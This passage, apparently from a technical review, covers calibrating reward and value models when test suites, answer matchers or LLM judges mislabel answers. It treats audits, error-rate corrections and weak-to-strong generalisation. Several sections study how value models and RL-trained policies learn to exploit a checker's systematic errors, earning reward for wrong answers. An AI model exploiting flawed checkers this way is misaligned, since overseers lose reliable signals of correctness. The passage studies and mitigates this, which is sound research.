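The table shows the ECE of one reward model's scores before and after this retraining, for three of the six policies. The AIME problems come from 2024 and 2025 and are harder than those used for retraining.

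| Policy | Problems | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AIME | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 |

The tiny ECE in the last row is weak evidence that the value model predicts well. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of the AIME problems in one attempt, so a model that always predicted zero would also have a tiny ECE.

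Simpler methods, such as temperature scaling, apply the same correction to every score. They helped when a reward model overestimated everything, but typically failed on AIME. If an answer to an easy problem and an answer to a hard one both score 0.8, these methods must change both scores by the same amount. The retrained model can use the problem and the steps so far to tell the two answers apart.

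Better calibration greatly improved accuracy. With the original scores, the rule for choosing the number of attempts allotted about one per MATH-500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% right. With the retrained model's 10th percentile, the rule used 64% of a 64-attempt budget, and Llama-3.2-1B got 46.2% right, close to the 47.6% it reached with the full budget.

### Overestimation and other errors

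Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a score's error into two parts:

score − test policy's success rate = (score − labelling policy's success rate) + (labelling policy's success rate − test policy's success rate)

Suppose a value model scores a half-written answer at 0.80. The labelling policy, which wrote the completions used to produce the training labels, would finish that answer successfully 70% of the time, and the policy now in use would do so 45% of the time. The score is 0.35 too high for the policy now in use, with 0.10 of the error coming from imperfect training and 0.25 from the change of policy. More training data of the same kind would reduce only the error from imperfect training.

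Their method trains several predictors on top of one language model. A small network gives more weight to the predictors that seem most reliable for each answer, and a second adjustment shifts weight towards the lower predictions. The researchers tested it on four sets of problems with images. They sampled 16 completions from each step and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to judge which were correct.

The new method reduced average ECE from 0.257, for a standard process reward model, to 0.186. The positive Brier score counts only the squared error of scores that are too high. For the standard model it was 0.195 out of a total Brier score of 0.209, so 93% of the squared error came from overestimation. The new method reduced this part to 0.148, while the part due to underestimation rose from about 0.015 to 0.026. Lowering the scores in this way is worthwhile when the policy is weaker than the labelling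 policy, but it could make the scores less accurate for a stronger policy.

### Equal at selection, unequal in training

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a coding agent's patch will pass the repository's tests. A version trained on 500 examples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481 against test outcomes on SWE-bench Verified. With 100,000 examples, the ECE was 0.07.

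The ratio of passes to failures in the training data also affected calibration. The ECE on patches from the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max was 0.121 with two passes per failure and 0.541 with eight failures per pass, although the AUROC barely changed (0.755 and 0.738). This agent passes 67% of the time, but only 11% of the examples in the second mix were passes, so a model that learned the 11% rate would score the agent's patches about 0.56 too low on average.

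The study compared two early reward models, A and B. Using A to choose the best of several patches raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points, and using B raised it by 4.5 points. But A's AUROC was 0.095 higher, and its ECE was about a third of B's. When the researchers used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while the one trained with B collapsed.

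Choosing the best patch depends only on which one gets the top score, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every patch. B often gave low scores to patches that passed and high scores to patches that failed. The experiment can't separate the effects of B's poor calibration and poor ranking. Ranking within a task probably mattered more, because the training algorithm, GSPO, compares patches for the same task much as GRPO does. Adding 0.2 to every score would ruin the calibration without changing those comparisons.

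### Errors that training and test labels share

These results show that scores can predict verdicts well on new problems, but no comparison with verdicts can show whether the verdicts are right. A matcher that rejects 45° in training when the reference answer is π/4 will do the same on test problems, so a value model that scores such answers near zero will look calibrated even though they are correct.

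Shum and colleagues' labels carry this risk because both the training labels and the test outcomes came from repository tests. The researchers note that such tests are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue.

Using a different checker for the test labels exposes only the errors that the two checkers don't share, so wrong answers that both accept go undetected. A judging model that accepts 45° would reveal a gap, but not which checker was wrong.

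One can add a third part to Qiao and colleagues' equation, the difference between the test policy's pass rate and the share of its answers that are correct. If the 45% success rate in the example came from the running example's checker, which accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, only 37.5% of the completions would be correct. The score of 0.80 would then be 0.425 too high, but comparing it with that checker's verdicts would show only 0.35 of the error.

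### An audit with two reliability diagrams

Suppose the running example's checker has marked 10,000 finished answers, and a value model has given each one its exact pass probability. The model scores 4,000 answers at 0.23, 3,000 at 0.55 and 3,000 at 0.87. An auditor draws 100 passes and 100 failures at random from each group and has all 600 adjudicated. A simple random sample of 600 would contain only about 23 failures with a score of 0.87, too few to show how often the checker rejects good answers in that group.

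| Score | Pass rate | Correct among 100 passes | Correct among 100 failures | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 41 | 1 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 86 | 6 | 0.50 ± 0.04 |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 98 | 35 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |

The last column gives estimates reweighted to the original mix of passes and failures. In the bottom row, 87% of answers pass, so the estimate is 0.87 × 0.98 + 0.13 × 0.35 = 0.90. Without reweighting, the auditor would find 133 correct answers out of 200, or 67%, and wrongly conclude that the score of 0.87 was far too high.

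The auditor then draws two reliability diagrams with the same scores on the horizontal axis. The first plots the pass rate, and all three points lie on the diagonal. The second plots the estimated share of correct answers, and the point at 0.23 lies far below the diagonal, the one at 0.55 slightly below, and the one at 0.87 slightly above. Judging by the 95% confidence intervals, the gap at 0.23 is clearly real, but the other two are barely larger than chance would explain.

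Locating the fault requires both diagrams. Here the value model predicts verdicts perfectly, so the gap in the correctness diagram comes from the checker, and more training on the same labels would not close it. If the points were also off the diagonal in the verdict diagram, the value model would need work too. Reporting each gap with its margin of error is better than giving a single ECE for the correctness diagram, because chance differences in either direction add to ECE, so a small audit gives a figure above zero even when there is no real gap.

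The sample should also cover easy and hard problems separately, because a checker that is too lenient on one kind and too strict on the other can look accurate on average. A person's rating is a better measure of difficulty than the pass rate, because an easy problem can have a low pass rate if its tests reject correct fixes.

An audit of unfinished answers also needs to include answers cut off at different points. Hathidara found that step number and output length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in recordings of agents in three simulated environments. In two of the three, they predicted it better than the agent's trained confidence did. A score may therefore look informative mainly because it reflects how far the attempt has got. The adjudicators should judge completions sampled from the unfinished answers, since a half-written answer is not yet right or wrong.

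Adjudicators should not see the score or the verdict, because someone who knows that a program passed may search less carefully for a bug. They also should not skip the answers that are hardest to judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that every estimation method it compares is biased if the chance of a label being missing depends on what the label would have been. Subtly wrong programs are probably harder to judge than obviously broken ones, so dropping the unresolved cases would make the checker look better than it is.

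### What an audit of passes leaves out

In the example, 5,180 of the 10,000 answers passed, and the audit implies that about 826 of those (16%) are wrong. Auditors are often tempted to examine only the passes, since these errors seem to be the main danger.

The false positive rate also depends on how many of the 4,820 failed answers are wrong. If all of them are, the rate is 826 ÷ (826 + 4,820), or 15%. If only half are, it is 826 ÷ (826 + 2,410), or 26%. An audit of passes alone gives a lower limit for the rate, but it can't show how many correct answers the checker rejected, so it can't distinguish these cases.

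After reweighting, the full audit gives a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 5%. The unweighted sample would suggest a false positive rate of 23%, because 75 of its 333 wrong answers had passed.

The same problem arises in medicine. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually apply the confirming test only to people with at least one positive result, but estimating both error rates usually requires independently confirming everyone's status.

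### How many answers to adjudicate

Suppose an auditor adjudicates answers drawn at random and finds 200 wrong ones, of which the checker had accepted 30. The estimated false positive rate is 15%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.05

The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. The margin depends on the number of wrong answers, and halving it takes four times as many. If 90% of the policy's answers are correct, the auditor must adjudicate about 2,000 answers to find 200 wrong ones.

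A margin of 5 points is precise enough for some uses but not for others. If the false negative rate is known to be 5%, then in the group with a 0.23 pass rate, a false positive rate of 10% would mean that 15% of answers are correct, while a rate of 20% would mean that only 4% are. In the group with a 0.87 pass rate, the same two false positive rates would give 91% and 89%.

Real margins are usually wider than this because checker errors cluster by problem. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had passed the tests for the Python tasks in MBPP but failed a stronger suite, and found that 47.6% were really wrong. If the programs were independent, the margin would be about 2 points. Zhang's interval, which allows for clustering by task, runs from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as one from 66 independent programs.

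### Correcting the pass rate with known error rates

Once an audit has measured the error rates, an auditor can estimate how many answers are correct in a much larger set that has only verdicts. Rogan and Gladen gave the method in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their estimator rearranges the earlier formula for the pass probability:

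share correct = (pass rate − false positive rate) ÷ J

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had found that the test was positive for 94.1% of infected people and negative for 96.9% of uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

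The estimate's standard error is 3.7 percentage points, however, so the data are consistent with an infection rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which the earlier study measured on only 32 uninfected people. An auditor who estimated a matcher's false positive rate from 32 wrong answers would have a similarly imprecise estimate of how often a policy is right, if the policy is rarely right.

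The estimator can also give impossible values. If a checker passes 10% of a policy's answers and its false positive rate is assumed to be 15%, the estimated share of correct answers is below zero. Unless sampling error explains this, the assumed rate does not apply to these answers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the method to language models used as judges and calculate when it is more precise than adjudicating a random sample and ignoring the judge. For a judge that makes both errors equally often, the correction can be more precise only if each error rate is below about 15%, and the advantage is greatest when half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini, a small model,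 was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

A judge's error rates can differ between policies, so rates measured once can't safely be reused for every policy. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

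### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no error rates. It takes the average prediction over a large set and subtracts the average amount by which predictions exceeded the truth in a small labelled sample. The checker's verdicts can serve as the predictions. Suppose 55% of 10,000 answers pass. In a separate random sample of 400 adjudicated answers, 56% pass and 51% are correct, so the verdicts overstate correctness by 5 points. The estimated share of correct answers in the large set is therefore 50%.

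The method doesn't require accurate predictions. A bad checker widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. However, Song and colleagues show that the intervals are too narrow if the predictions come from a model trained on the adjudicated sample.

If the predictions (here, the verdicts) are poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, computed from the data. A weight of 0 removes them from the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), an application to automatic evaluation, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight.

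The table compares the 95% margins, in percentage points, for the running example's checker with 400 adjudicated answers and verdicts on 10,000 others.

| Method | Half of answers correct | A tenth of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicated answers alone | ±4.9 | ±2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.8 | ±4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 | ±3.5 |
| The same, with the best weight | ±3.0 | ±2.4 |

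When only a tenth of the answers are correct, Rogan–Gladen and the unweighted method are both less precise than ignoring the checker. With the best weight, about 0.4, the weighted method is modestly more precise than ignoring the checker. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found the weighted method more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for pass/fail labels.

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays accurate when the share of correct answers differs between the audit and the larger set, as long as the checker's error rates are the same in both. Suppose an auditor measures the 5-point overstatement on problems of medium difficulty and applies it to hard problems with a 23% pass rate. Prediction-powered inference gives 18% correct, while Rogan–Gladen gives the true 10%. The weighted method is the better choice when the auditor has a fresh random sample from the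 answers in question, but Rogan–Gladen is safer when the auditor relies on an old audit of a different mix, provided there is reason to think that the error rates have not changed.

Any such correction can save only a limited amount of adjudication. Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that using a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. When the policy is right 95% of the time, the checker in the running example is slightly less accurate than the policy, and the best weight cuts the number of true labels needed by 37%.

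### When the adjudicators are wrong

All these methods treat adjudicated correctness as the truth, but Zhang's MBPP audit shows how hard it is to adjudicate correctness accurately. The stronger suite had about a hundred tests per task, compared with about three in the original. Even so, in many cases its tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task had ruled out, required a convention that the task left open, or ran into time and memory limits.

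The figure for programs that were really wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as Zhang found more faults in the stronger tests. Each new rule could only lower the share, so the fall doesn't prove that 47.6% is exact. In an earlier blind check by hand, 8 of 24 judgments turned out to depend on peculiarities of the tests. In the check that replaced it, evidence overturned 6 of 20 classifications of programs as wrong.

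Adjudication errors can make a checker's estimated false positive rate too high or too low. Suppose half of all answers are correct and the checker accepts 15% of the wrong ones. If adjudicators misjudge 5% of answers at random, they label some correct answers as wrong. The checker accepts most of those, so its estimated false positive rate rises to 19%. Now suppose the adjudicators' only mistake is to approve 5% of the wrong answers, all with subtle faults that the checker also misses. Those answers are left out of the estimate, which falls to 10.5%.

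Adjudicators who rely on the same tests as the checker are likely to make the second kind of mistake. They have a better chance of finding what the checker missed if they write their own tests from the task description or compare the program with an independent solution. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers methods that epidemiologists use when no perfect test exists. Many of these methods assume that different tests err independently, which is doubtful for two test suites that overlook the same unusual inputs.

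## Does a value model copy its checker's mistakes, and can they be removed?

A value model copies the checker mistakes that it can predict from the text it sees. The other mistakes only compress its scores, and simple arithmetic can undo this compression once someone has measured the checker's error rates. The arithmetic does little to correct copied mistakes, and fixing them usually requires better labels.

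### Which mistakes the model can learn

Suppose a value model can tell correct programs from wrong ones and recognise individual bugs. It sees the task and the program but not the tests. The checker accepts 15% of wrong programs, and one common bug is the median program's failure on even-length lists. The table shows the scores the model learns for wrong programs, depending on which ones the checker accepts.

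| Wrong programs that pass | Score with the even-length bug | Score with other bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A random 15% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Every program with the even-length bug and no others | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Programs whose bug the task's hidden tests miss, which happens 15% of the time for every bug | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first two rows show the difference between random and persistent errors described earlier. Random errors compress the range of the value model's scores but keep their order correct. When a checker bug decides the verdict, the model learns to treat triggering the bug as a sign of success.

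With hidden tests, a program that mishandles lists of even length always passes or always fails on a given task, depending on whether the tests include such a list. The model can't see the tests, so on a new task it predicts the average pass rate over similar tasks. But if the training data contain dozens of answers to each task, the model can learn that one task's tests miss the bug. It will then score buggy programs near 1.00 on that task and 0.15 on tasks it has never seen. A fair evaluation therefore needs tasks that aren't in the training set.

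An audit can show whether a model has learned to predict its checker's mistakes. If the checker passes wrong answers at random, those that passed should have the same average score as those that failed. In the earlier audit of 10,000 answers, both averages would be 0.35 after reweighting. If the wrong answers that passed averaged 0.70 and those that failed averaged 0.10, the model would be predicting which wrong answers the checker passes.

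### When the model is right and the label is wrong

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a capable "student" model on labels from a weaker "supervisor", has measured this kind of copying. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels written by smaller models and reported how much of the performance gap each student recovered. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the student would score 80% with true labels, a student that scores 70% with the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap.

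The largest students often recovered more than half on standard language tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, which is the task most like a value model's.

A student can give the right answer despite a wrong label because it already learned a good deal in pretraining. The labels identify which concept the task is about, and fitting the supervisor's individual mistakes tends to take longer. But a flexible student with unlimited data would eventually reproduce the supervisor exactly and be no more accurate than it. In the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy against the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data.

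Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. Stopping according to the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points. Held-out labels from the same supervisor contain the same mistakes, so a model that learns to reproduce them scores higher on those labels.

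In an experiment by Burns and colleagues, how easily mistakes could be copied mattered as much as how many there were. They trained linear classifiers, the students, on a language model's internal features, using labels from a supervisor. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its predictions and barely improved on it. When they instead flipped true labels at random, keeping the same label accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, the student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

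In a more extreme test, the supervisor's label was written into the prompt, and students recovered 0.2% of the gap instead of about 20%. Students also learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels fell on the longest prompts. A checker mistake tied to an answer's format is probably just as easy to learn.

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger student models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The researchers suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to learn from limited data. Value models are less protected by this difficulty, because developers often train them on millions of verdicts, and many checker mistakes follow simple rules.

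Burns and colleagues reduced copying by adding a loss term that increases the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same term is risky for a value model, because if a half-written answer really has a 50% chance of success, confidence in either outcome is a mistake.

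### Later work on inherited errors

Later theory gives more precise conditions for a student to improve on its labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated fits) in the student can compensate for too little in the teacher. It helps more when the penalty suits the true pattern. They also show that a student can learn easy features of a task from its teacher while relying on pretraining for features the teacher can't capture.

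*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found that the gain from weak-to-strong training depends on the student and supervisor having complementary knowledge. A student that makes the same mistakes as its supervisor has little basis for correcting them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor should be well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student rely on the supervisor's errors. A pass/fail checker is poorly suited to the calibration requirement because its verdicts don't include a confidence level.

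In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study linear students trained with squared error, where a supervisor's error splits into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the largest component of the supervisor's error lies outside what the student can represent.

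Limited capacity is therefore useful only if the model doesn't need the features it fails to learn to judge correctness. A value model that can't recognise the even-length bug won't reward it, but also can't penalise it when a better checker catches the bug.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't show which case applies. In one of their examples, two situations look identical without true labels, but training on the same supervisor raises the squared error by 1 in the first and lowers it by 3 in the second. Any method that doesn't use true labels will make the wrong choice at least half the time in one of them. Their theorems cover linear learners, not fine-tuning of a whole network, so the exact figures don't carry over to real value models.

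### Inverting the formula

If the checker's error rates are known and the same for all answers, one can convert each score into a probability of correctness. Rearranging the earlier formula for the pass probability gives

correctness probability = (pass probability − false positive rate) ÷ J

In the running example, a score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.15) ÷ 0.80 = 0.50, which is the true chance. This applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each score instead of to an overall pass rate, so the error rates must hold for each kind of answer, not just on average.

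Suppose the checker's false positive rate is 0.30 on hard problems and 0 on easy ones, with equal numbers of wrong answers to each, so the average is still 0.15. The false negative rate is 0.05 on both. Suppose also that there are two equally large groups of answers, one to hard problems and one to easy ones, and that each answer has a 0.10 chance of being correct.

| Problems | True correctness | Pass probability | Corrected with average rates |
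|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.365 | 0.27 |
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.095 | −0.07 |

The two corrected values average 0.10, so the correction is right over the whole set, but it is off by 0.17 in each group. For hard problems it gives 0.27, which is still better than the uncorrected 0.365. For easy problems it turns a nearly correct score into −0.07, which is impossible for a probability. Using each group's own error rates would give 0.10 in both rows, but would require measuring those rates separately.

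If the formula uses the same pair of error rates for every answer and J is positive, it also can't change how answers are ranked. If a value model ranks a buggy program above a correct one, the corrected scores will too. The correction can therefore improve a decision about how many attempts to generate, but not the choice of the highest-scoring answer.

### What label-noise theory adds

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to build the correction into training. It assumes each label flips independently, with one probability for positive items and another for negative ones. For any loss, it constructs a replacement loss whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the true label.

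For cross-entropy or squared error, the gradients match those from replacing each verdict, 1 or 0, with

(verdict − false positive rate) ÷ J

In the running example, the label for a pass becomes 1.0625 and the label for a failure becomes −0.1875. Correct answers pass 95% of the time, so their average label is 0.95 × 1.0625 − 0.05 × 0.1875 = 1. Wrong answers pass 15% of the time, so their average label is 0.15 × 1.0625 − 0.85 × 0.1875 = 0. Training on these labels therefore moves the model's predictions towards the probability that an answer is correct.

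The correction makes training noisier. The distance between the two labels grows from 1 to 1/J, so averaging them to the same precision as the original verdicts takes 1/J² times as many answers, which is 1.6 times as many for J = 0.80 and 100 times as many for J = 0.10. If the assumptions hold, label flips do little harm with enough data. On a synthetic dataset, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

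Cutoffs need correcting too. In the running example, keeping only the answers that are more likely correct than not requires a cutoff at a pass probability of 0.55. A cutoff of 0.50 would also keep answers whose probability of being correct is as low as 0.44.

Menon and colleagues showed in 2015 that the cutoff that minimises balanced error, the average of a classifier's false positive and false negative rates, is the same with corrupted labels as with true ones. When the checker's error rates are constant, an answer is more likely than average to be correct exactly when it is more likely than average to pass, so this cutoff can be chosen without knowing those rates. Menon and colleagues also prove that balanced error is essentially the only measure whose best cutoff stays the same under arbitrary corruption. Choosing the best cutoff for most other purposes requires some knowledge of the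 error rates or of how often answers are correct.

Neural networks often train better with a "forward" correction. The model outputs a probability of correctness, and the training code converts it into a pass probability before comparing it with the verdict. In the running example, an output of 0.50 becomes 0.55. The loss is lowest when the output is the true probability of correctness, and all labels stay between 0 and 1. Changing the labels or the loss directly, as Natarajan and colleagues do, is called a "backward" correction.

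*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2016) found that the forward version often did better. The corrected networks usually came within a few percentage points of networks trained on clean labels, but poor estimates of the noise removed most of the benefit on one dataset with many classes. The paper left noise that varies from item to item as an open problem.

A forward correction doesn't prevent a network from memorising individual flipped labels. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes a floor for the training loss, because randomness in the labels limits how low the loss can go without memorisation. If half of all programs are correct and the running example's checker errs at random, even a model that recognises every correct program has an average cross-entropy of 0.31. A training loss below that suggests memorisation. A loss reliably below 0.31 on new problems would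 mean that the model can predict the checker's errors, so they aren't random and the correction's main assumption is false.

### Correcting the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops both corrections for training a policy. Its backward correction requires both error rates, and it uses the corrected label described above as the reward for each answer.

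Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It reweights each answer's contribution to the policy update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker. With a false negative rate of 0.05, weights of 0.05 for a pass and −0.95 for a failure have this property:

- Correct answers get an average weight of 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.
- Wrong answers get an average weight of 0.15 × 0.05 − 0.85 × 0.95 = −0.80.

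The policy therefore moves away from wrong answers and, on average, leaves correct ones alone. A different false positive rate would change the −0.80 but not the zero, so it would affect only the size of the step. A value model can't ignore the false positive rate in this way, because the correct number for it to output depends on both error rates.

A backward correction applied before GRPO normalises a group's rewards would have no effect, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and normalisation undoes both changes. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after normalisation.

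Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected (about 10% of them, according to Gupta and Joshi). With a checker deliberately set to reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that estimates the error rates from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

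### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction on errors that break its assumptions. Some earlier studies had reported that policies learn almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset and found that eight were right.

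Zhu and Kang cleaned the dataset by removing problems whose supposedly wrong reference answer was correct. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and math-verify compared the reference answer with the list. GPT-5 then looked for matches that math-verify had missed because of formatting. Zhu and Kang checked samples of 100 by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until a new sample contained no errors. If GPT-5 Pro wrongly listed an answer as valid, the only effect was to remove one usable problem. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

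Those answers were mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and Kang then trained. With the wrong answers as the key, it finished 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another set of competition problems, than the same model trained with correct answers. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average training reward was still 149% higher than with correct labels, because it already tended to make the mistakes that the key rewarded. Its benchmark accuracy peaked after about 200 training steps and then declined, while the model with correct labels kept improving until about step 600.

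When half the labels were wrong, the forward correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate. All five modified algorithms they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels.

An average error rate is little help here. Suppose half of the problems have a wrong answer key, so the checker rejects every correct answer to them and accepts the 40% of the policy's wrong answers that match the key. J is −0.40 on those problems and 1 on the others, where the checker makes no mistakes. If the policy solves every problem half the time, the average false positive rate is 0.20 and the average false negative rate is 0.50, so J appears to be a usable 0.30.

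A value model that could identify the problems with wrong keys would learn a pass probability of 0.20 for those and 0.50 for the rest. Correcting with the average rates would turn 0.20 into 0 and 0.50 into 1, although the true chance of a correct answer is 0.50 for both groups. Within a problem that has a wrong key, the corrected values would still rank the rewarded mistake above the right answer. Such a problem violates the condition in the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues that J be positive for every item.

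*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong label's influence depends on whether the policy can produce an answer that matches it. If the answer key is a random number, every attempt usually fails and GRPO gets no signal from the problem, but if the key is a common mistake, the policy can learn that mistake.

Zhu and Kang found similar results with natural errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One author reviewed each of 600 sampled items and another checked the corrections. They changed 372 items (62%). Across five models of 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected items gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. Models trained on the original labels with the forward correction still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected data.

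These experiments trained policies, so they don't measure how much a value model's calibration would worsen. They also don't show that Cai and colleagues' method fails on ordinary formatting errors, where it produced gains. But the algebra that makes an average correction fail also applies to a value model's scores.

### Repairing labels or recalibrating scores

Persistent mistakes are often easier to repair than random ones, because one faulty test suite or answer key can produce many wrong labels. If a problem has 56 labelled solutions, correcting its answer key and rerunning the matcher fixes every wrong label the key caused. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang could predict which test suites would accept wrong code by examining 16 programs per task. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false positives.

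To correct false negatives, the TinyV system from Xu and colleagues sends only the answers rejected by the rule-based matcher to a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The judge's false positive rate is unknown, so it may accept some wrong answers that the matcher had correctly rejected. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* describes a method that instead revises suspect labels during training, and reports average gains of 3.6% to 3.9% on mathematics benchmarks similar to the training data.

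Recalibration corrects the value model's scores without changing the model or its training labels. An auditor judges whether each of a few hundred answers is correct, then fits a curve from the model's score to the share of answers that are correct. For the audit in the previous section, the curve would map 0.23 to 0.10, 0.55 to 0.50 and 0.87 to 0.90. Inverting the formula gives the same values, but only the inversion requires the checker's error rates to be the same at every score.

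A single curve still averages over answers with the same score. Suppose equal numbers of answers to hard and easy problems score 0.365. At the error rates used earlier, the hard ones have a 0.10 chance of being correct and the easy ones 0.38. The curve would map both groups to their average, 0.24, which is too high for the hard problems and too low for the easy ones. Separate curves for hard and easy problems would fix this and could also correct the ranking of answers from different groups, but each curve needs its own adjudicated sample.

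Li and Cai's theory gives some reason to expect that a small sample of true labels can help. In their setting, the number of true labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Similarly, correcting a few known weaknesses in a checker should take far fewer labels than training a value model from scratch.

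| Method | What it requires | Can it change the order of answers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting scores with average rates | Both error rates | No | Rates may differ between kinds of answer |
| Correcting the value model's training loss | Both error rates and retraining | Not in theory, if the rates are constant | The same, and training is noisy when J is small |
| Recalibrating on adjudicated answers | A few hundred expert judgments | Only between groups with separate curves | The curve may not fit a new policy or new problems |
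| Repairing labels | A better checker or corrected keys, and retraining | Yes | Undetected faults remain |

If the audit finds persistent mistakes that the value model has learned, repairing the labels is better than recalibrating, which would leave most of the bad rankings in place. If the mistakes look random, the rankings are already sound and recalibration is usually enough. Repairing the checker changes its error rates, so any earlier calibration curve needs to be refitted after the value model has trained on the new labels.

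## What happens when search picks the answers with the highest predicted success?

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers usually gives better results than picking one at random. But on hard problems, wrong labels can stop the improvement early, and with some value models, sampling more answers makes the results worse. This happens even if the policy and the value model stay fixed during the search.

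### The ceiling on best-of-N

Of 1,000 answers to the running example's hardest problem, 100 are correct. The checker passes 230 answers, 95 of them correct, and fails 770, 5 of them correct. Suppose a value model predicts the checker's verdict on every finished answer without error. It scores the 230 passing answers at 1 and the other 770 at 0. Correct and wrong answers that pass get the same score, so best-of-N picks a passing answer at random.

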